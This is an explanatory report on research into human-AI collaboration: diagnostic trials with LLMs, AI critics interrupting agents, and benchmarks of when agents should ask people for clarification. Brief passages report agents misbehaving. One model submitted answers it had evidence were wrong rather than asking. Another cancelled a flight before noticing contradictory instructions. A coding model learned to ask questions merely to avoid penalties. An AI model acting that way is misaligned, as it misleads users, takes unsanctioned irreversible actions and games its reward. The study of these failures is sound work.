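The citations did not give the physicians that ability. When the physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. But when they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 where none did. CORA was right more often when physicians judged that a source supported its answer, but the citations also made its remaining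 errors harder to resist. The study did not randomly assign physicians to see good or bad citations, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

AI advice can persuade people without helping them spot the AI's errors. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they were shown a wrong reading that they believed came from an AI.

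A person who has seen the AI's answer is therefore no longer an independent check on it. One remedy, examined in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), is for a person and an AI to decide independently and for a second person to settle any disagreement. Across ten datasets, when the AI was right, this procedure was right 10.4 points more often than people who received AI advice. It also sometimes endorsed the AI's errors, but the AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. These results compare the procedure with people who received advice, not with the AI alone.

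As AI improves, the room for synergy may shrink. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical cases and describe a "dominance trap", in which an AI's large advantage discourages people from making the corrections that synergy needs. They also found that synergy can survive some over-reliance if people and the AI tend to make different mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a theoretical model, in which synergy is possible only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. That interval narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's. For example, a reviewer who reads the same search results as the planner has much more overlap with it than a traveller has with a booking system that doesn't know her plans.

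### Physicians with and without an LLM

Medicine has some of the best randomised evidence, and several trials have also tested the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

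The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial became well known for the 92% figure, but it is weaker evidence than the other results because it comes from three runs through the six cases. The researchers had also refined the prompt for those runs, while the physicians wrote their own, so some of the gap may reflect skill with prompts rather than a refusal to believe good answers.

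Several members of the same team then tested whether a better-designed system would help in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), using the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the physician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they answered first and then revised, and 75% without AI.

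This is a positive result for augmentation. The unaided score and the AI's score were both close to those in the 2024 trial, so Everett and colleagues credit the design of the collaboration rather than a better model. However, the baseline consisted of the first answers of the physicians who later revised, not answers from a separate group, according to the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Some of their improvement might have come from taking a second look.

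The trial did not find that physicians and AI together did better than AI alone. The AI alone averaged 87%, slightly above both groups of physicians. The difference was not statistically significant, but the AI's average came from only 30 responses, too few to show that the combination was as good as the AI. After physicians who answered first saw the AI's opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

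The physicians also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues told the model to form its own view before considering the physician's answers, but they included those answers in the same message, and the instruction did not keep the model independent. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list repeated all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list overlapped completely with the physician's initial answers in only 3% of cases. A compound system could do better by using one model call to diagnose the case without the physician's answers and another to compare the two sets of diagnoses.

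Other trials have found larger gains, especially where unaided scores were low. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports a randomised trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan who scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which 77.5% of the leading diagnoses were correct with ChatGPT-4o and 32.4% without it. The students with ChatGPT also did better than ChatGPT alone. Such synergy is rare, and it is surprising here because the 2024 meta-analysis found it mainly where people were better than the AI. But the trial used only three cases, so ChatGPT alone could easily have scored differently on another three.

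*RareLens* (2026), a system for the care of rare diseases, performed far better alone than physicians did when using it. The system completed the whole sequence of clinical steps correctly in 21.3% of cases, compared with 10.0% for physicians using it and 0.8% for unaided physicians. Assistance raised the physicians' success rate about twelvefold, but it was still less than half the system's own rate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled clinical studies and likewise concluded that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone.

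All these studies used written cases or exam questions. The strongest test with real patients took place in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an LLM in their records software. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. For those with the LLM, GPT-4o read their notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they could ignore.

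The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the LLM and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Clinicians' notes were better with the LLM, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. No patients received care from the AI alone, so the trial can show whether the LLM helped clinicians (augmentation), but not whether clinicians and the LLM together did better than either alone (synergy).

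It does provide evidence on how the officers handled the advice. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions clinically unjustified. At most 277 of these could have involved advice that was neutral or unsafe (82 alerts) or followed in full (195 alerts), so at least 439 were failures to follow safe advice in full.

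## When does correcting a system mid-task help, and when does it do harm?

The Kenyan clinicians received advice from an AI and could ignore it. An AI agent can also receive advice, when a person or a second model acting as a critic watches it work and steps in before it finishes. This correction can fix a run that was going wrong or spoil one that was going well. We can't tell which happened from a single run, because we don't see how it would have ended without the correction.

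### Recoveries and disruptions

The way around this is to run the same tasks twice, once with the agent alone and once with the intervention, and compare the results task by task. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, did so with an AI critic that interrupted an agent whenever it predicted failure. One pass through 100 questions, with an agent running on the small model Qwen-3-8B, gave these counts:

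| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | 35 | 7 (recoveries) |
| Succeeds alone | 11 (disruptions) | 47 |

The agent answered 58 of 100 questions correctly alone and 54 with the critic, including 47 that it answered correctly both times. With the critic, it recovered seven questions it had missed alone but got 11 wrong that it had answered correctly alone, a net loss of four.

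Let p be the baseline failure rate, here 42 in 100. The recovery rate r is 7/42, or 0.17, and the disruption rate d is 11/58, or 0.19. Recoveries then make up p × r of all tasks and disruptions (1 − p) × d, so

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is the earlier formula for a reviewer's effect, with p in place of e. The change is above zero only if

p > d / (r + d)

With the rates above, the threshold is 0.53. The agent failed only 42% of the time, so the critic lowered its score.

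Vasudev and colleagues also ran a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where the same agent failed 89% of the time. They estimated r at 0.12 and d at 0.56, so an interruption was far more likely to spoil a good run than to save a bad one. The threshold was 0.56 / 0.68, or 0.82. Since 0.89 is above that, the formula predicts a gain:

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

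That is 4.5 percentage points. The intervention pays only because there are so few good runs to spoil. If the agent failed 40% of the time and the rates stayed the same, the result would be

0.40 × 0.12 − 0.60 × 0.56 = 0.048 − 0.336 = −0.288

In 100 tasks, the critic would save about five and ruin about 34.

The rates would probably not stay the same, because an agent that fails less often may also respond differently to correction. Some recoveries and disruptions also happen by chance, since agents do not give the same answer every time. Qwen-3-8B averaged 57% on the 100 questions, and at least one of two runs without a critic succeeded on 68%. If each run scored the average, the agent succeeded on 11% of the questions only in the first run and on another 11% only in the second. Comparing those two runs would give a "recovery rate" of 26% and a "disruption rate" of 19% with no critic involved.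 Anyone who measures r and d should therefore also run the agent alone a second time, to see how many outcomes change without correction.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained the critic in these experiments, a small language model, on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled with whether the run eventually succeeded. On new tasks, it distinguished failures from successes well, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. This means a randomly chosen failure had a 94% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, compared with 50% for random guessing.

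The critic intervened when the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, up to three times per task. In one version, it undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. In the other, it left the action in place and sent the agent a message that it predicted failure and that the agent should reconsider. The researchers tested each version with the critic's raw scores and with scores rescaled to match actual failure rates more closely. The last column of the table gives the range across these four variants.

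| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success alone (%) | Change with the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 questions) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | −3.6 to 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | −29.3 to −25.5 |
| GAIA (30 assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | −34.5 to −30.0 |
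| ALFWorld (202 chores) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | −0.8 to +0.5 |

No variant beat the agent working alone on GAIA or on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The largest gain was 2.8 points on ALFWorld, close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect. A high failure rate did not guarantee a benefit. Working alone, Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks, and it did worse with the critic.

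Early interruptions caused most of the damage. On HotPotQA, every disruption began with an interruption in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. For example, when asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, the agent immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic objected, the agent searched, the critic objected again, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

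The critic's AUROC of 0.94 did not prevent this because AUROC measures only how well the critic ranks runs, and a critic can rank well while interrupting far too often. In the pass through 100 questions described above, it interrupted at least three times on 78 of them, although the agent alone would have failed only 42. Better timing might not have helped much. In a separate comparison on the same benchmark, Qwen scored 57% alone, 51% with the critic, and 49% when interrupted at random equally often. Allowing interruptions only after the fifth step gave a score of 53%.

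How the agent reacts seems to matter more. Before rescaling, the critic interrupted GLM about 2.5 times per task and MiniMax about 2.8 times. Undoing actions on HotPotQA left GLM's score unchanged but lowered MiniMax's from 64% to 38%.

Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before anyone switches on such a critic. The developer runs the tasks with and without it, estimates p, r and d, and goes ahead only if p is comfortably above the threshold. The advice is sound, but a pilot of that size will detect only large effects. The ALFWorld agent succeeded on about 11% of the pilot tasks, so each pass through the 50 tasks gave only five or six successes from which to estimate d. The researchers calculate that even three passes through 100 questions can reliably detect only changes of five points or more. A pilot would have caught MiniMax's collapse but could easily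 miss a three-point loss.

The published rates also warrant caution. For Qwen, the paper lists 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions across HotPotQA and GAIA combined, which would be a net gain by the formula. But all four variants lowered Qwen's score on both benchmarks, so the counts and scores cannot come from the same runs.

No person intervened in any of these experiments. The formula is simple arithmetic, so it also holds for a human supervisor, but the measured rates may not. This critic could only undo a step or warn of failure, whereas a traveller can tell the planner that Newark is the wrong airport. The rates from HAS-Bench don't show whether human supervisors would do better or worse, because its human partner was simulated.

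### People who edited plans and checked steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an assistant that writes a step-by-step plan and then carries it out. The 248 participants, recruited online, each worked through six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. Some could edit the plan before the assistant acted, some could check and change each action as it came, some could do both and some neither. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, an outdated model, so its success rates are a poor guide to how current products perform, but the pattern of help and harm is still informative.

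The researchers graded plans from 1 to 5, and three of the six started at a perfect 5. Editing lowered the average grade of all three, and the alarm plan fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 depending on the group. A perfect plan has no faults to fix, so p is zero and editing can only leave the plan as good as it was or make it worse. Editing also slightly lowered the grade of the flawed TV repair plan.

Letting people edit the plans improved only the currency plan, which put two transactions in one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so when nobody could edit the plan, it skipped a transaction and failed every time. When people could edit it, 10% to 13% of them ended with a correct result. One click on a "split step" button fixed the plan, but most people did not notice the problem. Among participants who could only read the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan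 to work.

Checking the actions helped most on the trip to Japan, where the plan was perfect but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. With no human input, 6% of these tasks succeeded. Checking each action raised this to 23%. Editing the plan without checking the actions gave a success rate of only 3%, because the errors came from a later component. Checking seemed to hurt slightly where the assistant was already reliable. Success fell from 95% to 89% on the alarm task and from 98% to 91% on the flight task, though chance could explain both declines.

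Across the six tasks, the assistant succeeded 54% of the time alone, 53% when people checked its actions, 47% when they edited its plans and 56% when they did both. None of these differences was statistically significant, but editing led to a small, statistically significant drop in average plan quality. He and colleagues compared different groups of people, so they could measure only the net effect, not r and d separately.

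Participants who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who checked actions reported more effort. People were less confident about whichever stage they had taken part in. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, so they were not careless. He and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was that nobody could tell how a line in the plan would turn into an action. Someone rewording a step of the alarm plan could not see that the new wording would make the assistant set the wrong alarm.

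### A supervisor trained on the effect of its own advice

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, got much better results from intervening during a run. Their supervisor is also an AI. It watches a search agent answer questions and quickly judges whether the next action matters much to the outcome. If so, it reasons at length and writes a note of one to three sentences, for example naming the exact search to run next. The agent sees the note for only one action.

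For training, the researchers took moments from the middle of earlier runs. At each moment, the supervisor wrote four different notes, and the agent continued twice from each note and twice without one. Training rewarded notes whose runs ended better than the group average, which included the runs without a note. The quick judgement learned to pick out the moments where a note changed the outcome most, for better or worse, while the search agent stayed the same.

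For comparison, Shen and colleagues used the same supervisor model to write a plan before the run or to check the answer afterwards, each with and without training. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, and by another model's judgement of whether the answer was right. The table shows the change from the agent working alone, averaged over seven sets of questions.

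| When the supervisor acts | F1, untrained | F1, trained | Judged correct, untrained | Judged correct, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run (planning) | +1.0 | +3.2 | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| During the run (steering) | +1.8 | +6.7 | +1.6 | +6.8 |
| After the run (checking) | −1.1 | +2.2 | −0.7 | +0.9 |

Trained steering was clearly the best on both measures and averaged fewer than one note per task. Without training, intervening mid-run had no reliable advantage over planning, which did better when a model judged the answers. The trained supervisor also improved agents built on three models it had not seen in training, by 5.9 to 15.8 points. This is more hopeful than the result in the Intervention Paradox, where the same critic's effects varied widely between agents.

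Training mattered even more when the supervisor watched a team of five agents and could comment on what they passed to each other. An untrained supervisor lowered the team's F1 by 1.0 point when it intervened at about a quarter of the turns, and by 7.1 points when it intervened at every handover. A trained supervisor raised F1 by 3.9 and 5.3 points in the same two conditions. But even the trained supervisor made the team worse on two of the three sets of questions that need only a single fact.

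### Why the results differ

Vasudev and colleagues trained their critic to predict whether a run would fail, while Shen and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether intervening would change the result. The formula can also apply to a single moment in a run, with p, r and d describing what would happen from there. A failure predictor estimates only p, but the decision to intervene also depends on r and d. For example, even if an agent is certain to fail, intervening doesn't help when it is too late to change the result.

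In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and giving up. Where a good failure score was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and giving up in 48%, so a high score alone didn't show which to choose. They then trained two otherwise identical controllers, one to predict failure and the other to predict the value of handing over. The average shortfall from the best option, counting both success and cost, was 0.51 with the first and 0.09 with the second.

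That comparison used an ideal expert. Zhang and colleagues then ran a test on 300 new tasks with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as the helper. A controller trained on the outcomes of intervening handed tasks to the helper less often than one that reacted to predicted failure (35% of tasks against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%). The benefit was small on two sets of reasoning problems, including HotPotQA, where the only help available was for the same model to check its answer and try again.

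The content of a correction also matters. "Search for this actor's other films" gives the agent information about the task that "please reconsider" does not. The best evidence involving people comes from Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026). *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* describes how they gave the coding agent Claude Code ten hours to train a small language model. The agent tended to pick one training method and keep adjusting it. The researchers went back to the middle of a finished run, told the agent to switch to a specific different method, and compared the result with what it had originally achieved on its own in the same remaining time. The instruction led to a better model on all three tests, by up to 17.4 points on school mathematics problems. When they told the agent only to reconsider its approach, it reaffirmed its current method every time.

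Lim and colleagues tried this on one run per test and chose when to intervene and which new method to use themselves. Their result therefore shows what a well-informed person can achieve, and a typical user might do much worse. Detailed feedback does not guarantee a good result. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their critic's stock warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without the critic, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

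How often a system intervenes also explains some of the difference. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tested one controller with and without a rule for when to stop intervening. Without the rule, it intervened at a rate of 93% and lowered the agent's score by 0.071; with the rule, the rate fell to 23% and the score rose by 0.034. Frequent intervention can also help, though. When Shen and colleagues set their trained supervisor to intervene as often as possible, the gain grew to 17.1 points. The supervisor ran on a stronger model than the agent did and told the agent what to search for, so at that rate it may have been doing much of the task itself.

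Many interruptions are also unnecessary because agents often correct themselves. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites and found that the agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. Agents corrected 55% of errors on general computer tasks and 33% on a separate set of web tasks, which a different agent carried out. A supervisor who reacted to every visible mistake would have interrupted unnecessarily about half the time, although agents that corrected an error did not always finish the task.

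Much of this applies to the people in Plan-Then-Execute. They had to judge a plan before anything had gone wrong, could not see what their edits would do, and received no feedback to teach them when editing helped. By contrast, those who checked the trip to Japan could see an itinerary that did not fit the request, and had a specific correction to make. None of these studies gave people the kind of practice that Shen and colleagues gave their supervisor, so we don't know whether people would improve with it.

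### Choosing among finished runs

Another option is to leave the agent alone, run it more than once and pick the best result. This cannot spoil a good run, because every run stays as it was. If two runs both succeed or both fail, the choice makes no difference to the success rate. Only the tasks on which they disagree are at stake. If those make up a share c of all tasks, and the judge picks the successful run with probability a, the gain over a single run is

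c × (a − ½)

If exactly one of two runs succeeds on a fraction c of tasks, a perfect judge choosing between them raises success by c/2 compared with guessing, and the worst possible judge lowers it by c/2. With MiniMax on HotPotQA, a perfect choice between two runs would have raised success from 64% to 75%, so choosing wrongly every time would have lowered it by about 11 points. Interrupting the same agent lowered success by 25 to 29 points.

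Choosing between two finished runs also had a larger possible benefit than undoing actions. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that on HotPotQA, a perfect critic that undid actions only in runs that were going to fail would gain 4.0 to 7.7 points for the three agents, while perfect choices between two finished runs would gain 6.7 to 11.0 points. When they used their actual critic to choose, it picked the right run in seven of 11 disputed cases with GLM and two of eight with Qwen. These cases are too few to show how good the critic was, but choosing is clearly not easy. The experiments did not test how well people would choose.

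Finished runs at least give a judge more evidence. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents report their confidence at every step of long web research tasks. Halfway through, this confidence barely distinguished runs that would succeed from runs that would fail, with an average AUROC of 0.60. By the end, the AUROC had risen to 0.85. The agents kept switching lines of search, so their early doubts were often about ideas they later dropped.

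Li and colleagues then compared two ways of using the confidence scores. One made the agent stop and rethink whenever its confidence dropped mid-run. The other let the agent finish and, if its final confidence was low, made it start again with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three sets of questions.

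The advantage depends on being able to discard a run. A web search leaves nothing behind, but a coding agent changes files that its later steps have to build on. In coding tasks, agents changed direction less often and their confidence halfway through was more informative (AUROC 0.66 to 0.78), so there is more reason to step in early. Waiting can also leave the agent stuck. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent doing crafting tasks got expert help only after a set number of failures. It still crafted a wooden sword every time when help came after five failures. On the harder task of crafting a stone pickaxe, its success rate dropped sharply if help came after more than three, because by then it often could not recover.

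Waiting also makes no sense when the user has new information, because two finished runs would be no better if both pursued a goal the user had given up. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents on tasks in which the user added, revised or withdrew a request partway through. The updates generally raised success, although agents often carried on with the old assumptions.

Both approaches are useful in the travel assistant. Searching for flights uses few resources and books nothing, so the planner can prepare three itineraries without interruption and let the traveller choose one. If her meeting moves to Friday, she should tell the planner immediately, because all three itineraries would otherwise be for the wrong day. Once she has chosen, the booking tool can't pay for three trips and keep the best, so any correction has to come before it charges the card.

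## When should the system ask a person?

A traveller whose meeting moves to Friday knows to tell the planner, but she is less likely to realise that her request left out the hotel budget. An agent may notice the gap while it works, and it then has to either guess or ask her for clarification, which is different from asking for permission.

### The ask-or-guess rule

An agent should ask when the expected loss from guessing, reduced by the chance that the person cannot help, exceeds the cost of interrupting. Let g be the chance that the guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, h the chance that the person gives a correct answer in time, and c the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask when

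g × L × h > c

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a quarterly report without knowing whether the user means fiscal or calendar quarters. Suppose the agent's guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, a wrong guess means an hour of rework, and a question takes five minutes of the user's time. Guessing then leads to an average of 18 minutes of rework (0.30 × 60). If the user is sure to know the answer, asking saves 13 minutes on average. If there is only a 50% chance that the user knows, asking still prevents an average of nine minutes of rework, more than the five minutes it takes. If that chance is below about 28%, asking takes more time than it saves on average, so the agent should guess.

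This calculation weights everyone's minutes equally. If the agent does the rework and the user loses only ten minutes reading the report again, the expected loss is three minutes, and the agent should guess.

Now suppose the user is in meetings and won't reply for three hours. If the agent stops and waits, asking saves 13 minutes of work but delays the report by three hours. That is worthwhile only if the user minds an hour of delay less than about four minutes of work. If the agent guesses and carries on, it will finish before the reply comes, so the reply may reveal a mistake but can't prevent the rework. The agent can also send the question at once and start on the parts of the report that don't depend on the answer, which avoids much of the delay if there are enough such parts.

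Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more general rule for an agent that can choose among many questions and actions. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. V(now) is the expected value of the best action under those probabilities. For each question, the agent predicts the possible answers, finds the best action after each one, and averages the results to get V(after). It then picks the question with the highest value of

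V(after) − V(now) − c

and acts without asking if no question scores above zero. In the report example, V(now) is −18 minutes, V(after) is 0 and c is 5, which again gives 13.

Under this rule, a question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however unsure the agent is. If only one flight is left, a planner gains nothing by asking whether the traveller prefers mornings. In 18 of 20 test conditions, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative, such as asking whenever the model's stated confidence falls below a threshold. Its weak point is its reliance on an LLM's probability estimates. If the model is confident in a wrong assumption, it will set g near zero and calculate that asking has no value.

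### How long an answer stays useful

Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They used 84 tasks with incomplete instructions, kept the agents from asking questions, and supplied the missing information at a set point in each run. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three tries succeeded, for two of their three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that require tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real software. "Goal" means the instructions left out what the agent should produce, and "input" means they left out which data to use.

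| When the information arrives | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 57 | 83 | 83 |
| After 10% of the run | 78 | 46 | 86 | 100 |
| After 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 | 92 |
| After 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 | 79 |
| After 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 | 79 |
| After 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 | 75 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 | 63 |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal lost about three quarters of its benefit between 10% and 30% of the run, and all of it by 70%. Information about inputs added only three points at 30% and 50%, although Gulati and colleagues conclude that it stays useful until about halfway. On SWE-Bench Pro, even information that arrived after 90% of the run raised success, which contradicts their claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each figure covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task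 and model, so small differences mean little. On the third benchmark, a simulated company, agents failed most tasks even with full information, and timing made little difference.

In a separate test on the simulated company, agents could question a simulated user at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude. On MCP-Atlas, that would be too late for most questions about the goal.

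### HiL-Bench and Ask-F1

An agent can't always ask at the start, because some gaps in its instructions become apparent only during the work. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps. They took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could usually solve, and had specialists remove or obscure three to five details in each. One database task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick".

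The agent can ask questions through a tool named ask_human, but another LLM answers them. This LLM has a list of the hidden details and supplies one only if the question targets it. It replies "irrelevant question" to anything else, including questions that are merely too broad. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to base its questions only on the description of a database task, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database.

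The benchmark scores questions with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that target a gap) and recall (the share of gaps that the agent's questions find):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and finds four of them. Recall is 80% and precision is 4/50, or 8%, so

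Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 0.145

or 14.5%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

Ask-F1 weighs needless questions against missed gaps in the same way for every task, regardless of how much harm each does in practice. If a task has five gaps, an agent that asks one good question and stops has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, so it scores 33%, although it can't complete the task. An agent that finds all five gaps with 50 questions can complete it but scores 18%. At five minutes each, 50 questions would take more than four hours, which is absurd for a small repair but might be acceptable where a mistake would waste weeks of work.

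The next table gives the results from April 2026. "Solved" means that at least one of three tries succeeded.

| Model and domain | Solved with full information (%) | Solved when it had to ask (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Ask-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
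| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |

Even Opus, the best of the four on database tasks, fell from 90.7% to 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average and missed most of the gaps. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but nearly two thirds of them did not address a gap.

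Opus did not always ask a question when it noticed a problem. An LLM judge attributed 20 of its failures on database tasks to pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. In eight of these, Opus had evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway, although it could have asked.

Like HAS-Bench, HiL-Bench doesn't show how often an agent needs to ask a person during ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models solved it no more than 5% of the time without asking, so an agent that never asks will almost always fail. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's study of ordinary use, in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, paused to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. That comparison doesn't show whether the agent asked as often as it should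 have.

A fair test of judgement also needs tasks on which the agent should go ahead without asking. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a contradiction. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the clear version and refuses or asks for clarification on the other. An agent that always asks scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Some agents recognised the problem only after acting, including one that cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

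Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, as of early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 solved 79.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 77.3% and Grok 4.7 solved 76.0%, about twice the 38.3% that Opus 4.6 solved. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the original paper, where Opus 4.6 solved about 24% across both domains. Since the tasks are nearly impossible without asking, the newer models must be finding most of the gaps.

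Models can learn to ask better questions. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3 32B with a reward that gave 0.3 points for each question that hit a gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and, at the end of the task, added the share of gaps found. In a task with four gaps, this makes a question worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a new gap. Training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about software. Rewards need to be chosen carefully, though, because a model may learn to ask for the wrong reason. One coding model learned to ask questions to avoid penalties.

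The software around the model also affects whether the model asks. In Scale Labs' *HiL-Dynamics*, tuned instructions raised the share of HiL-Bench tasks solved from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code. Instructions that work well for one agent therefore may not work as well for another.

### Several agents and one person

HiL-Bench gives each agent a helper who is always available. In practice, one person may run several agents, and each answer makes the other agents wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically. Each agent has one task and lacks one detail. In each period, even while a question is waiting, it can search existing records for the detail or work on parts of the task that don't need it. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.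 If an agent finds the detail first, it withdraws its question. The aim is to minimise the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

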